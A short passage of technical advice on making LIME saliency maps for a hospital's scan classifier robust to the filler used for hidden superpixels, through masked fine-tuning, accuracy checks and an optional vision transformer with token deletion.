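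If the maps agree across seeds but change with the filler, more samples won't help. The hospital should then fine-tune the classifier on scans with about half of the superpixels hidden, using several fillers and the same segmentation settings that LIME will use. It should put the fine-tuned classifier into service so that the maps explain the classifier doctors use. It should also check accuracy on clean scans, accuracy with half of the superpixels hidden, and whether maps made with black, grey and blurred fillers agree. If the maps still change with the filler, the hospital can switch to a vision transformer and delete the hidden tokens, which needs no filler, but it would still have to test whether missing regions push the predictions towards "healthy".
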